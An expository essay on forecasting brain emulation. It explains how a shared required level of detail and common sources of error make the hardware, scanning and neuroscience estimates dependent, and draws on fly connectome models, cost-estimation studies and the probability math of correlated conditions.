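A hypothetical example with three levels of detail shows the effect on a forecast. Suppose the right level is coarse with probability 1/4, middle with probability 1/2 and fine with probability 1/4. By some year, hardware and scanning each have a 90% chance of being ready if the level is coarse, 50% if it is middle and 10% if it is fine. Once the level is fixed, the two are independent, so the probability that both are ready is the product of their individual probabilities.

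| | Coarse | Middle | Fine | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the level | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | |
| Hardware ready | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Scanning ready | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Both ready | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.33 |

The last column is an average over the three levels, weighted by their probabilities. For both ready, it is

0.25 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.33

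A forecaster who knew only that each requirement had a 50% chance of being ready, and treated the two as independent, would put the chance of both being ready at 25%. Most of the true figure comes from the case where coarse detail is enough, because both requirements are then easy to meet. The probability that neither is ready also rises, from 25% to 33%, because both are likely to be late if fine detail is needed.

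If the forecaster learned that the hardware was sufficient, the probability that scanning was ready would rise from 50% to 66%. Sufficient hardware makes it more likely that the required level of detail is coarse, and scanning is usually ready at a coarse level. If the forecaster already knew the required level, learning that the hardware was sufficient would not change the probability that scanning was ready.

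The example can also represent the looser link among levels 4 to 6. Suppose the coarse and middle levels use the same scan, which has a 60% chance of being ready, while the fine level needs a different one with a 20% chance. Scanning still has a 50% chance of being ready overall, but the probability that hardware and scanning are both ready falls from 33% to 29%. If every level used the same scan, the link between hardware and scanning would disappear, and the probability that both are ready would return to 25%.

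### Adding understanding

The requirements discussed so far get harder to meet at finer levels of detail. The Uncertain Future's FAQ groups understanding with scanning, which would imply that understanding gets harder too. But according to Sandberg and Bostrom, the amount of understanding needed "tends to increase radically" as the model becomes coarser, while the computing power needed falls.

To include this, suppose that neuroscientists have a 10% chance of understanding enough by the given year if the level is coarse, 50% if it is middle and 90% if it is fine. Understanding is then 50% likely overall, like hardware and scanning. The probability that hardware and understanding are both ready is

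0.25 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.17

This probability is below the 25% expected if the two were independent, because whatever makes one easy makes the other hard. The probability that hardware, scanning and understanding are all ready is 8.5%, compared with 12.5% under independence, because the negative links between understanding and each of the other two outweigh the positive link between hardware and scanning.

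The result depends heavily on how understanding varies with the level:

| How understanding varies with the level | Hardware and understanding ready | All three ready |
|---|---|---|
| Easier at finer levels (10%, 50%, 90%) | 17% | 8.5% |
| The same at every level (50%) | 25% | 16.5% |
| Harder at finer levels (90%, 50%, 10%) | 33% | 24.5% |
| All three treated as independent | 25% | 12.5% |

Every row uses the same 50% chance for each requirement, but the probability of having all three almost triples from the first row to the third. Assuming independence could therefore make a forecast of brain emulation too high or too low.

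The Uncertain Future asked for one date that covered both scanning and understanding. With the figures in the first row, the probability that both are ready is 17%. If a user enters that figure and the tool multiplies it by the 50% for hardware, the result is 8.5%, which is exactly right. This works because hardware is positively correlated with scanning and negatively correlated with understanding, and the two effects cancel in this symmetrical example.

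This works only if the user has already allowed for the negative link between scanning and understanding. A user who instead multiplied 50% by 50% for those two would get 12.5% for all three. The cancellation also fails if only one of the two is in doubt. The tool still gives 25%, but the right answer is 33% if the doubt is about scanning and 17% if it is about understanding. The direction of the error therefore depends on which part of "brain knowledge" is the likely bottleneck.

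### Does finer copying really need less understanding?

Simulating the brain in finer detail may require less understanding of how it works, partly because the laws governing small things are general. A chemist can describe how two molecules react without knowing what part of the brain they are in, but someone who wants to replace a whole region with a simple program has to know what that region computes. For example, some scientists suspect that the brain uses synchronised rhythms to combine information about an object. If such rhythms arise from the properties of neurons, an accurate model of the neurons will produce them, even if the programmers don't know about them.

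Understanding the brain better can also reduce the amount of computing an emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom expected that early emulations might have to be more detailed than later ones, since researchers would not yet know what they could safely leave out. For example, a group may have to simulate the chemistry of synapses, and pay for a bigger computer, until it understands them well enough to replace that chemistry with a short equation.

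Understanding a circuit can mean knowing why it has a certain structure or knowing how its parts respond to signals. More detailed models need less of the first kind of knowledge but more of the second. In 2008, neuroscientists had identified about 10 major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators, which are chemicals that change how neurons respond, and they were still finding others. About 200 kinds of molecule were involved in changing the strength of synapses. A coarse model might summarise this chemistry in a few numbers, but a model at level 7 would have to include about a thousand proteins and other substances in each compartment, along with their interactions.

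Detailed models also have more unknown parameters. Sandberg and Bostrom described experiments in which researchers adjusted the ion channels of a model neuron until it behaved like a real one. Different combinations could produce the same activity, but these were fairly isolated from one another, so all the values had to be quite precise. The general laws of electricity aren't enough to determine these values.

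The example may also exaggerate the negative link because it pairs each possible state of the world with only one kind of copy. If a coarse copy of the brain would work, a more detailed one should work too. So a project that lacked the theory for a coarse model could build a finer one instead, if it had plenty of computing power.

The argument for a negative link is strong for the scale as a whole, because simulating molecules requires less theory of the mind than writing a program for each brain region. It is much weaker between levels 4 and 6. These levels all start from individual neurons, so none of them requires a theory of what whole regions do, and each step adds chemistry that someone has to measure. A forecaster who expects the required level to fall in that range has little reason to assume a strong negative link and some reason to consider a positive one.

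### What models of small brains have shown

Researchers have begun to compare levels of detail in small animals, but they can't yet do so in a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues recommended a "detail-first" strategy, in which researchers would collect wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual worms, young zebrafish and fruit flies to find out which details a faithful model needs.

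Fruit flies are now especially useful for this because scientists have complete maps, called connectomes, of the neurons and synapses in their nervous systems. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presents one that the Janelia research campus, Google and their partners made of a male fly's brain and central nervous system.

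A connectome records how many synapses join each pair of neurons. It doesn't record how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it or how each neuron responds electrically (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). The simplest models fill these gaps by making all neurons identical. Each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold, which is about the least detailed form of level 4. One such model covers 127,400 neurons of the adult fly's brain, and *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) counts it as a whole-brain model, though with highly simplified neurons.

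In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) tested how far this approach can go. They built a model of 172,433 neurons and 35.7 million synapses from the connectome of one female fly, using an earlier model's settings unchanged. They then stimulated 15 pathways whose roles in behaviour were already known and judged the results against pass marks they had written down beforehand.

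Seven pathways passed. Stimulating the model's sugar sensors, for example, activated a neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthparts, and stimulating its bitter sensors suppressed the response. Four pathways failed and the other four gave partial results. Minnick and colleagues traced several of the problems to things that a connectome leaves out:

- **Electrical synapses.** The neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump did not activate the jumping muscle's motor neuron. In a real fly, gap junctions help connect the two, but the connectome shows only 13 chemical synapses. When the researchers added an electrical connection by hand, the signal got through.
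- **Background activity.** Some steering neurons work by reducing the activity of the legs on one side. The model was silent at rest, so there was nothing to reduce. With a little random activity in every neuron, some of the expected reductions appeared.
- **Synapse strength.** An odour activated 68% of the model's Kenyon cells, which help flies remember smells. In living flies, the figure is 5–10%. The researchers reduced the output of one class of neuron to 15% of its original strength, and the median response over eight odours fell to 6.8%.

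The third problem also affected learning. Most of the simulated flies' Kenyon cells were active all the time, so the flies learned to avoid an odour even if it had been absent during their training. After the correction, they avoided it only if they had smelled it during training.

None of these repairs needed much more computing power. They needed information that the scan had missed, or that a scan of dead tissue can't provide directly. If larger brains are similar, some failures of level-4 models will be reasons to postpone the dates for scanning and understanding, but not for hardware. The evidence is limited because Minnick and colleagues tested fairly simple behaviour and left out neuromodulators and the shapes of neurons. More complicated behaviour could still need level 5 or 6.

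They also ran the model in a simulated body, where it reached 95% of the odour sources in nine arenas. When they shuffled the connections but kept the number of connections for each neuron the same, it reached only 18%. This comparison matters because an impressive performance may depend little on the wiring. Soon after the release of the male connectome, people posted videos of virtual flies playing video games and trading cryptocurrency. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could locate did not run a full loop from the senses to movement. In some of them, a flexible program trained on top of the connectome produced much of the behaviour. Even in the experiment with the shuffled wiring, a hand-written rule calculated the direction of each turn, and the neurons determined only how strongly the fly approached or avoided the smell.

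Other researchers use machine learning to estimate the values that a connectome leaves out. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) reports on a model that connects a fly's nerve cord to 96 simulated leg muscles. When researchers prompted the digital fly to walk left or right, its neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord showed activity patterns similar to those in living flies. Results like this show that a fairly simple model can reproduce the activity, but they give less evidence about how much of it follows from the wiring alone.

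Training doesn't always find the right values either. One model of the fly's visual system takes its wiring from a connectome and learns 734 other values by training to detect movement. *FlyHack* (2026) notes that a group of trained versions correctly predicts the responses of many types of neuron, although nobody fitted the model to recordings of neurons. Individual versions are less reliable. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026) reports that no single version gets the preferred direction right for every subtype of T4 and T5, the neurons that detect motion. To get a better model, the researchers had to copy some of the values from one version into another. The same wiring and task therefore allow several solutions, and choosing between them requires measurements that the connectome doesn't contain.

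Adding detail doesn't remove this difficulty. BAAIWorm, a model of the roundworm *C. elegans*, divides each neuron into many compartments (level 5) and connects them to a simulated body. The worm has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* nevertheless describes BAAIWorm as a model of one kind of behaviour rather than of the complete nervous system.

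There may also be no single level of detail that is enough for every purpose. Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, studied how many neurons a simulation of the fly's nervous system needs to perform a task. A circuit of 148 neurons was enough to produce the rhythm of walking, and removing any one of three neurons stopped it from working. Unlike the full model, however, the circuit reportedly did not change its rhythm in response to the strength of the stimulus. A different task required a different set of neurons, and more than one circuit worked when larger errors were allowed.

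The experiments varied the number of neurons, not the detail within each neuron, but the same reasoning applies to detail. Neuromorphic AI need not copy any particular person, so it might work at a coarser level than an emulation of an individual. A forecaster should therefore decide what the copy has to do before assigning probabilities to levels of detail, and not assume that the same probabilities apply to both technologies.

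## Errors that several estimates share

Some causes of error have nothing to do with the brain and affect many estimates at once. Even a forecaster who knew exactly how much detail a brain emulation must copy could still predict dates for hardware, scanning and neuroscience that are all too early or all too late.

### Optimism, progress, money and tools

An optimist tends to set every date too early, and will probably also guess too low for the hardware requirement and too high for the budget. The last two errors have opposite signs, but both make the estimated hardware date too early. A pessimist makes the opposite errors.

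The overall pace of progress, which The Uncertain Future mentions alongside over-optimism, affects fewer inputs. Faster progress brings the hardware, scanning and neuroscience dates forward but doesn't change the hardware requirement, which is a fact about the brain. If microscopes are late, whether because of a general slowdown or because the forecaster is too optimistic about everything, the forecaster should also expect computers to improve more slowly. Only over-optimism is a reason to raise the estimated hardware requirement as well.

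Funding can create positive or negative dependence between the estimates. A government that prioritizes brain research may pay for microscopes, laboratories and a bigger computer, which brings all three dates forward, and a budget cut delays them together. But if the total budget is fixed, spending more on computers leaves less for microscopes, so faster progress on one means slower progress on the other. *Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2017) studies a similar choice between two technologies that get cheaper as people invest in them. Concentrating the money on one makes it improve faster, but leaves the investor more exposed if it improves less than expected.

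Tools that several fields share mostly create positive dependence between their forecasts. AI that traces neurons in microscope images, fits models to recordings and helps design chips would bring the scanning, neuroscience and hardware dates forward together, though not equally, because software can speed up image analysis much more easily than the construction of a chip factory. But demand for AI could also make chips more expensive for everyone else, which would delay the hardware date while the other two moved forward.

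### A shared part and an own part

The simplest model of these effects splits each error in two:

error of estimate i = shared part + own part

Each estimate's error is the sum of a shared part, which is the same for every estimate, and a part specific to that estimate. Suppose all the parts are independent with mean zero, and that the standard deviation is σ_c for the shared part and σ_u for each specific part. Each error then has variance σ_c² + σ_u².

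Two errors have only the shared part in common, so their covariance (the average of their product) is σ_c². Correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. Both errors have the same standard deviation, so that product is simply the variance of one error:

r = σ_c² / (σ_c² + σ_u²)

The correlation is therefore the shared variance divided by the total variance. If the shared error is typically half as large as the error specific to each estimate, r = 0.5² / (0.5² + 1²) = 0.2.

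For example, a forecaster might expect the hardware to be ready in 2035, the scanning in 2040 and the neuroscience in 2070. Each error has a shared part with a standard deviation of 6 years and an independent part with a standard deviation of 8 years, so the total standard deviation for each date is √(36 + 64) = 10 years. The correlation between any two errors is 36 / 100 = 0.36.

Suppose that scanning is ready in 2055, 15 years late. If the errors are normally distributed, the best estimate of the shared delay is 0.36 × 15 = 5.4 years, and the forecaster should move neuroscience from 2070 to about 2075. If hardware was also 15 years late, the best estimate rises to 72 / (72 + 64) × 15 = 7.9 years, which moves neuroscience to about 2078. A forecaster who treated the dates as independent would leave neuroscience at 2070 in both cases.

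Averaging forecasts doesn't remove the error they share. If a hundred experts forecast the same date with errors like these, the parts of the errors specific to each expert largely cancel out, but the average still has a standard deviation of just over 6 years. If their errors were independent, it would be 1 year.

The model can also represent causes that affect some estimates more than others, by multiplying the shared part by a different weight for each estimate. Weights with opposite signs produce a negative correlation, such as the one between the optimist's hardware requirement and budget.

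### Adding up many items

Shared errors matter most when a forecast adds up many items. The variance of a total is the sum of the items' variances plus twice the covariance of every pair. Suppose there are n items, each with standard deviation s, and every pair has correlation r. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, each with covariance r s², so

variance of the total = n s² + n(n − 1) r s² = n s² [1 + (n − 1) r]

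If the items were independent, the variance would be n s². With 30 items and a correlation of 0.2, the term in brackets is 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8, so the true variance is 6.8 times the independent figure. The true standard deviation is √6.8 ≈ 2.6 times the independent one.

| Number of items | True standard deviation ÷ independent figure, r = 0.2 | The same, r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
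| 30 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 7.8 |
| 1,000 | 14.2 | 24.5 |

A weak correlation has such a large effect because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of items. Thirty items form 435 pairs. Each pair adds a little to the variance, but together the pairs add far more than the items do on their own.

Forecasts of brain emulation also contain sums. A project's duration is the sum of the times its successive stages take, and the logarithm of a hardware requirement is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. With only three factors, a correlation of 0.2 widens the uncertainty in the result by less than a fifth, but splitting the same estimate into 30 smaller ones and treating them as independent would make it look much more precise than it is. A different rule applies when several conditions must all hold, because the forecast date is then the latest of their dates, not the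 sum.

### What cost estimators have measured

People who estimate the cost of space and defence projects have long worried about correlation, because a project's total cost is the sum of many separate estimates. Stephen Book, a specialist in the subject, derived the formula above for satellite engineers. His *Critical Cost Issues for Ground Systems* (2004) describes how one problem spreads. Trouble with a radar tends to make other parts of a satellite, including its power supply, heavier and more expensive. If one part is late, the project must keep paying the people who work on the others. When engineers discover a hardware fault late in a satellite's development, they often have to work around it with expensive changes to the ground software.

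Book included US Navy figures for 16 military software projects. On average, the finished programs had 63% more lines of code than planners had estimated. Fifteen were longer than planned and one was exactly as planned. If the errors had been independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance that all fifteen would be underestimates would have been about 1 in 33,000. The planners seem to have shared a tendency to underestimate. Druker (2008), in *A Non-Simulation Based Method for Inducing Pearson’s Correlation Between Input Random Variables*, cited studies in which 75–85% of US defence programmes went over their cost estimates.

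Those figures compare whole projects. To find out how the costs of different parts move together, Smart (2014), in *Robust Default Correlation for Cost Risk Analysis*, collected results from statistical models that predict the cost of each spacecraft subsystem. Analysts compare these predictions with actual costs. If missions that spent more than predicted on thermal control also tended to do so on structures, the two errors are positively correlated.

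| Source of the correlations | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| NASA/Air Force Cost Model, development | 0.21 |
| NASA/Air Force Cost Model, first unit built | 0.17 |
| Unmanned Spacecraft Cost Model | 0.16 |
| A study of average unit costs from 2000 | 0.2 to 0.4 |

The averages hide large differences. In the development figures, correlations among six hardware subsystems, such as the structure and the power system, average only 0.13. Those among six management, testing and support tasks average 0.57, probably because a delay to the whole project makes most of these tasks more expensive.

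The parts of one spacecraft share a schedule and a budget. Chip manufacture, microscopy and neuroscience have less in common, which suggests a lower correlation for technology forecasts. But analysts fit cost models to actual costs, so the models' errors don't include any optimism that the original estimates shared. A forecaster who can't correct for such optimism should use a higher correlation. Smart called the evidence "scant" because it came from only one kind of hardware and three models.

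With so little data, many estimators use the same default correlation for every pair of items. Book recommended 0.2 because, if estimators assume independence, the error grows very quickly as the true correlation rises from 0 to about 0.2, and more slowly after that. Smart preferred 0.63, which minimises the average percentage error in a project's standard deviation, assuming every correlation between 0 and 1 is equally likely. But Smart measured the error as a percentage of the estimated standard deviation. Measuring it as a percentage of the true one gives a default of about 0.25 for very large projects. The choice between 0.25 and 0.63 therefore depends on how one defines the error, and neither figure comes from measurements of real projects.

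Harris, McRitchie and Smart (2023), in *One Number to Correlate Them All*, described two commercial cost-estimating programs that now use a default correlation of 0.6. They argued that the costs of all parts of a project should have some positive correlation, because at least 80% of projects run late and a delay raises the cost of every part. In a 2014 handbook, the US Department of Defense and NASA recommended 0.3.

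All these defaults are better than assuming zero correlation if the true value is anywhere near those measured for spacecraft. For a project with 100 items, assuming a correlation of 0.2 when the true value is 0.6 makes the estimated standard deviation about 41% too small. Assuming independence when the true value is 0.2 makes it 78% too small. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, similarly advises in *Correlation between Cost Elements* that "Correlation should never be ignored."

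Positive correlation mainly changes the extremes of a total. In GAO's example, an estimate for building aircraft bodies, adding a correlation of 0.9 between related costs moved the 50th percentile only from $2.611 billion to $2.612 billion. The 80th percentile rose by $24 million, less than 1% of the total, so even a strong correlation has little effect on the total if the uncertainty about the items is small.

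Real projects can miss their estimates by much more. Smart described a satellite whose final cost was more than double the 95th percentile of its estimate, which the estimators gave it only a 5% chance of exceeding. Ignoring correlation makes such overruns more likely, but we can't tell from one case whether that was the cause. The estimators may also have been too confident about the cost of each part.

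### Errors in technology forecasts

There is less evidence about correlated errors between whole technologies, because researchers have mostly studied forecasts of one technology at a time. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost records for 66 technologies and tested forecasts for the 53 that had clearly become cheaper, from transistors to beer. For each one, they started at various past dates, extrapolated the average trend of the previous five years, and compared the forecasts with what happened. This gave them 6,391 forecasts, looking up to 20 years ahead.

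In their basic model, the logarithm of the cost follows a steady trend plus a random shock each year. A forecast for τ years ahead can go wrong in two ways:

error = τ × (true trend − estimated trend) + the sum of τ yearly shocks

If the forecaster estimates the trend from m yearly changes, the average squared error grows in proportion to

τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from the shocks and the second from the mistake in the trend. For a 20-year forecast based on five yearly changes, the terms are 20 and 80, so the mistaken trend accounts for 80% of the average squared error. Real errors grew with time roughly as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond could explain the excess by assuming that good and bad years tend to come in runs.

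They measured links between different years of the same technology, and not links between technologies. When they calculated the probability that solar panels would become cheaper than a hypothetical rival, they assumed that the two costs were independent. A shared error would have made that comparison *more* certain, because it moves both costs in the same direction. If each cost has standard deviation s on the logarithmic scale, the variance of the difference between them is

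2 s² (1 − r)

If the forecast dates for two technologies have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the gap between them is half what it would be if the dates were independent. Uncertainty about the general pace of progress can therefore make it hard to say when two technologies will be ready without making it much harder to say which will be ready first.

Farmer and Lafond's forecasts showed no clear bias up to 11 years ahead. Over longer periods, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although fewer technologies had records long enough to test this.

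More recent forecasts of energy technologies erred in the opposite direction. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared the actual 2019 costs of six technologies with earlier expert forecasts and with forecasts that statistical models would have made from the data available at the time. The models' central forecasts were closer than the experts' for five of the six technologies, according to *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's research information service. But every method underestimated progress in almost all of the technologies.

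Verdolini and the other researchers thought the likely cause was a change across the whole energy sector, driven by government policies and by social and market forces. That would be a shared error in the sense of the model above, since one unexpected development would have made many separate forecasts too pessimistic. The sample is small, however, because six errors with the same cause are closer to one observation than to six. The forecasts also extended at most ten years ahead, and CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* cautions that the researchers studied a single period and a group of related technologies.

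Surveys of wind energy experts show that consulting many people doesn't remove the errors they share. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* compares experts' answers from 2020 with those from 2015. Costs had fallen much faster than the experts predicted in 2015, and the new forecasts for 2050 are 50% lower than the old ones. If the experts' errors in 2015 had been independent, most of them would have cancelled out in the average.

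Using several methods may not help much either. Moore's law, in its general form, predicts that a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Wright's law predicts that it falls by a fixed percentage every time cumulative production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that the two methods' errors usually have the same sign and a similar size. So if both methods predict the same price for computing in 2050, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent forecasts would be.

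Defence estimators were too optimistic about costs, while energy forecasters were too pessimistic. A forecaster who doesn't know which case brain emulation will resemble can't correct for the shared error by moving every date by a fixed number of years. The forecaster has to treat the error as an uncertain quantity that could make all the dates earlier or later.

Assuming a single pace of progress for all technologies may also be too simple. *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics* (2020) reports that technological fields tend to develop together if their patents cite one another. Forecasts of patenting in a field were substantially better when they took account of linked fields. This suggests that the correlation should be higher between microscopy and image processing than between microscopy and chip manufacture, if the first two are more closely linked. However, a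 field can produce many patents without meeting the requirements for brain emulation any sooner.

Analysts must also decide how much of a technology's progress its different versions share. *The structure of technological learning* examines this for electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. Experience with one design may lower the cost of others, or the benefit may stay within one design or region. These assumptions lead to materially different cost forecasts even at the same learning rate.

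### Do people notice a shared source?

Forecasters could allow for shared errors if they noticed them, but experiments suggest that many people don't notice them. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked participants, mostly students in Bonn, to guess the number of items in an imaginary container and paid them for accuracy. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate. One group saw all four estimates, while the other saw A's estimate and the averages of A and B, A and C, and A and D.

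In one task, the first group saw four estimates of 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw A's estimate of 12, then 10.5, 11 and 6, which were the averages of 12 with each of the other estimates. They could work out the original numbers, because if the average of 12 and another number is 10.5, the other number must be 9. Both groups therefore had the same information and should have given the same answer. Averaging the four numbers on the second group's screen would give 9.88, because A's estimate would have a weight of 62.5% instead of 25%. The median answers were 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second.

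The groups' answers differed significantly in nine of the ten tasks. Enke and Zimmermann scored each person, with 0 for fully allowing for the shared source and 1 for ignoring it completely. In the main experiment, with 47 people in each group, the median score was 0.05 for those who saw the independent estimates and 0.68 for those who saw the averages. The second group's scores clustered around 0 and 1, so most people either corrected for the overlap or took the numbers at face value. Tripling the payments made people spend longer on the tasks but did not reduce the bias.

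The participants had more trouble noticing the problem than doing the arithmetic. All of them had shown beforehand that they could calculate the averages. With only two computers and one average, the bias disappeared. It came back when people received more messages based on the same two estimates, even though the calculation was no harder. The bias became much smaller when participants switched between independent and overlapping estimates, which drew their attention to the difference.

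In a more realistic task, Enke and Zimmermann gave people newspaper reports of two forecasts for the German economy, one from a single research institute and the other a joint forecast to which the same institute had contributed. The participants' answers again suggested they counted the institute's view twice.

Long-range forecasters can easily make the same mistake as each other. In The Uncertain Future, for example, the "Bostrom" preset for the hardware requirement and the "Markram" preset for brain knowledge both relied on the Blue Brain project. If that project was simulating the brain at the wrong level of detail, both presets could be wrong for the same reason, even though a user would see them under different names on separate screens.

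Long-range forecasting is in some ways harder than the experiment. The participants knew exactly how their information overlapped, whereas a forecaster may have to trace a figure through several publications to find its source. Forecasters also wait decades to learn whether they were right. Even quick feedback may not be enough, since Enke and Zimmermann found little sign of learning in a related trading experiment where participants saw the true answer after each round.

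Professional forecasters, however, have more than five minutes for each question, and they can check sources and consult colleagues. The participants also had to combine several pieces of evidence about one number, while someone forecasting brain emulation combines estimates of different quantities. The experiments therefore make it plausible that forecasters overlook shared causes, but they can't show how often this happens or how large the resulting errors are. Professional training doesn't seem to prevent the mistake entirely, because Smart reported in 2014 that cost estimators still often ignored correlation, years after Book had shown them how much it mattered.

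## What dependence does to the combined probability

If two conditions tend to hold together, a forecaster who treats them as independent will underestimate the chance that both hold and overestimate the chance that at least one does. The size and direction of the error therefore depend on how the forecast combines its inputs.

### When every condition must hold

GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* uses the example of a new house that isn't finished until it has passed an electrical test and a plumbing test. Each test has a 60% chance of being done on time, so GAO puts the chance that both are on time at 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. A third test with the same chance would reduce it to 22%.

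These figures apply only if the tests are independent. If one contractor runs both, a late electrical test is a sign that the plumbing test will be late too.

To allow for this, give each condition the value 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. If conditions A and B have probabilities p and q, these values have means p and q and variances p(1 − p) and q(1 − q). Their product is 1 only if both conditions hold, so their covariance is P(A and B) − pq. The correlation r is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which gives

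P(A and B) = pq + r √(p(1 − p) q(1 − q))

For the two tests, the square root is 0.24, so a correlation of 0.2 raises the probability that both are on time from 36% to about 41%.

Even without knowing the correlation, a forecaster can put limits on the answer. Both conditions can't hold more often than the less likely one does, and they have to overlap if their probabilities add up to more than 1:

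max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(p, q)

The limits for the two tests are 20% and 60%. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) illustrates such limits by drawing two events as shapes inside a square of area 1. If the shapes have areas of 0.29 and 0.22, they overlap by 0.29 × 0.22 = 0.064 when the events are independent. But the overlap could be as small as zero, if the shapes are apart, or as large as 0.22, if the smaller one is inside the larger. The correlation between the two events must therefore be between −0.34 and 0.83.

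With more conditions, the upper limit is still the smallest of the probabilities. The lower limit is 1 minus the sum of each condition's probability of failing, or zero if that is negative. GAO describes a Coast Guard ship whose preliminary delivery had to wait for 57 converging activities. If each activity had a 99% chance of being on time and the delays were independent, the delivery would have a 56% chance of being on time. Depending on how the delays were related, that chance could be anywhere from 43% to 99%.

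### When one route is enough

If either of two routes would do, the probability of success is the sum of their probabilities minus the overlap. Substituting the formula for the overlap gives

P(A or B) = p + q − pq − r √(p(1 − p) q(1 − q))

If two routes have probabilities p and q of success and correlation ρ, the probability that at least one succeeds is p + q − pq − ρ√(p(1−p)q(1−q)). For two routes that each have a 60% chance, this is 84% if they are independent and 79% if their correlation is 0.2. Under any form of dependence, the probability lies between max(p, q) and min(1, p + q), which are 60% and 100% here.

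Safety engineers face this problem when they install backups. Suppose two pumps each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and one working pump is enough. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in a million. If the failures have a correlation of 0.01, both pumps fail about 11 times in a million. Ferson and colleagues list fire, flooding, vibration and humidity among the causes that can disable several parts at once, and note that such failures can often outweigh random hardware failures.

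### From probabilities to dates

A technology that needs all of its parts arrives when the last part is ready, and one with alternative routes arrives when the first route is ready. The formulas above apply to each year separately, where p and q are the probabilities that the two parts or routes are ready by that year.

Reliability engineers do the same calculation for failures. A system with two pumps fails at the later of the two failure dates if either pump is enough, and at the earlier one if it needs both. *Use of stochastic orders and statistical dependence in error analysis* (Bhattacharjee, Nanda and Patra, 2025) proves that wrongly assuming independence causes errors in opposite directions for these two systems.

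In percentage points, the two errors are also the same size. One of the two dates must be the earlier and the other the later, so for any dependence

P(earliest ≤ t) + P(latest ≤ t) = p + q

If positive dependence makes it 8 points more likely that both parts are ready by 2050, it makes it 8 points less likely that at least one is. This exact trade-off holds only for two parts. For any number of parts, *Use of copula functions in error assessment* (Bhattacharjee, Nanda and Patra, 2025) shows that the chance that at least one is ready is never below the chance that all are, even if only one of the two chances is calculated assuming independence.

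### Normally distributed dates

So far, r has been the correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes in a given year. Forecasters more often think about the correlation between the dates themselves. If the dates have a joint normal distribution, there is an exact formula for the year in which each part has a 50% chance of being ready:

P(both ready) = 1/4 + arcsin(r) / 2π

Here r is the correlation between the dates, and arcsin(r) is the angle in radians whose sine is r. *The Bivariate Normal Copula* (Meyer, 2009) reports that the mathematician Stieltjes already knew this result in 1889.

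The formula has a geometric explanation. Possible pairs of dates can be plotted as points, with each date measured in standard deviations from its median. If the dates are independent, the points form a round cloud, and a quarter of them lie in the 90-degree wedge where both dates are earlier than their medians. Correlation stretches the cloud along a diagonal. Rescaling the plot to make the cloud round again widens the wedge by arcsin(r). In a round cloud, the share of points in a wedge is proportional to its angle. With r = 0.5, arcsin(r) is 30 degrees, so the wedge covers 120 degrees and contains one third of the points.

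For three dates, SAS's *Compute multivariate normal orthant probabilities* gives

P(all three ready) = 1/8 + [arcsin(r₁₂) + arcsin(r₁₃) + arcsin(r₂₃)] / 4π

where r₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second dates, and so on. This follows from the formula for two dates. A normal distribution is symmetric, so the probability that all three parts are ready, P₃, equals the probability that none is. If S is the sum of the probabilities for the three pairs, the chance that at least one part is ready is 3/2 − S + P₃. Then P₃ = 1 − (3/2 − S + P₃), so P₃ = (S − 1/2) / 2. With every correlation at 0.5, each pair has a probability of 1/3, S is 1 and P₃ is 1/4.

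The table shows the results for the year in which each part has a 50% chance, with the same correlation between every pair of dates:

| Correlation between dates | Both of two | All of three | At least one of two | At least one of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 17% | 0% | 83% | 100% |
| 0 | 25% | 12.5% | 75% | 87.5% |
| 0.2 | 28% | 17% | 72% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 25% | 67% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 35% | 60% | 65% |
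| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A correlation of 0.5 raises the chance of having both of two parts by a third, but doubles the chance of having all of three. The first row shows the most negative correlation possible for three dates. If two are early, the third has to be late, so the three parts are never all ready by their shared median year.

The correlations can also have different signs. Suppose hardware and scanning dates have a correlation of 0.5, and understanding has a correlation of −0.5 with each. The chance that all three are ready is then 8.3%, close to the 8.5% in the three-level example where understanding was easier at finer levels of detail.

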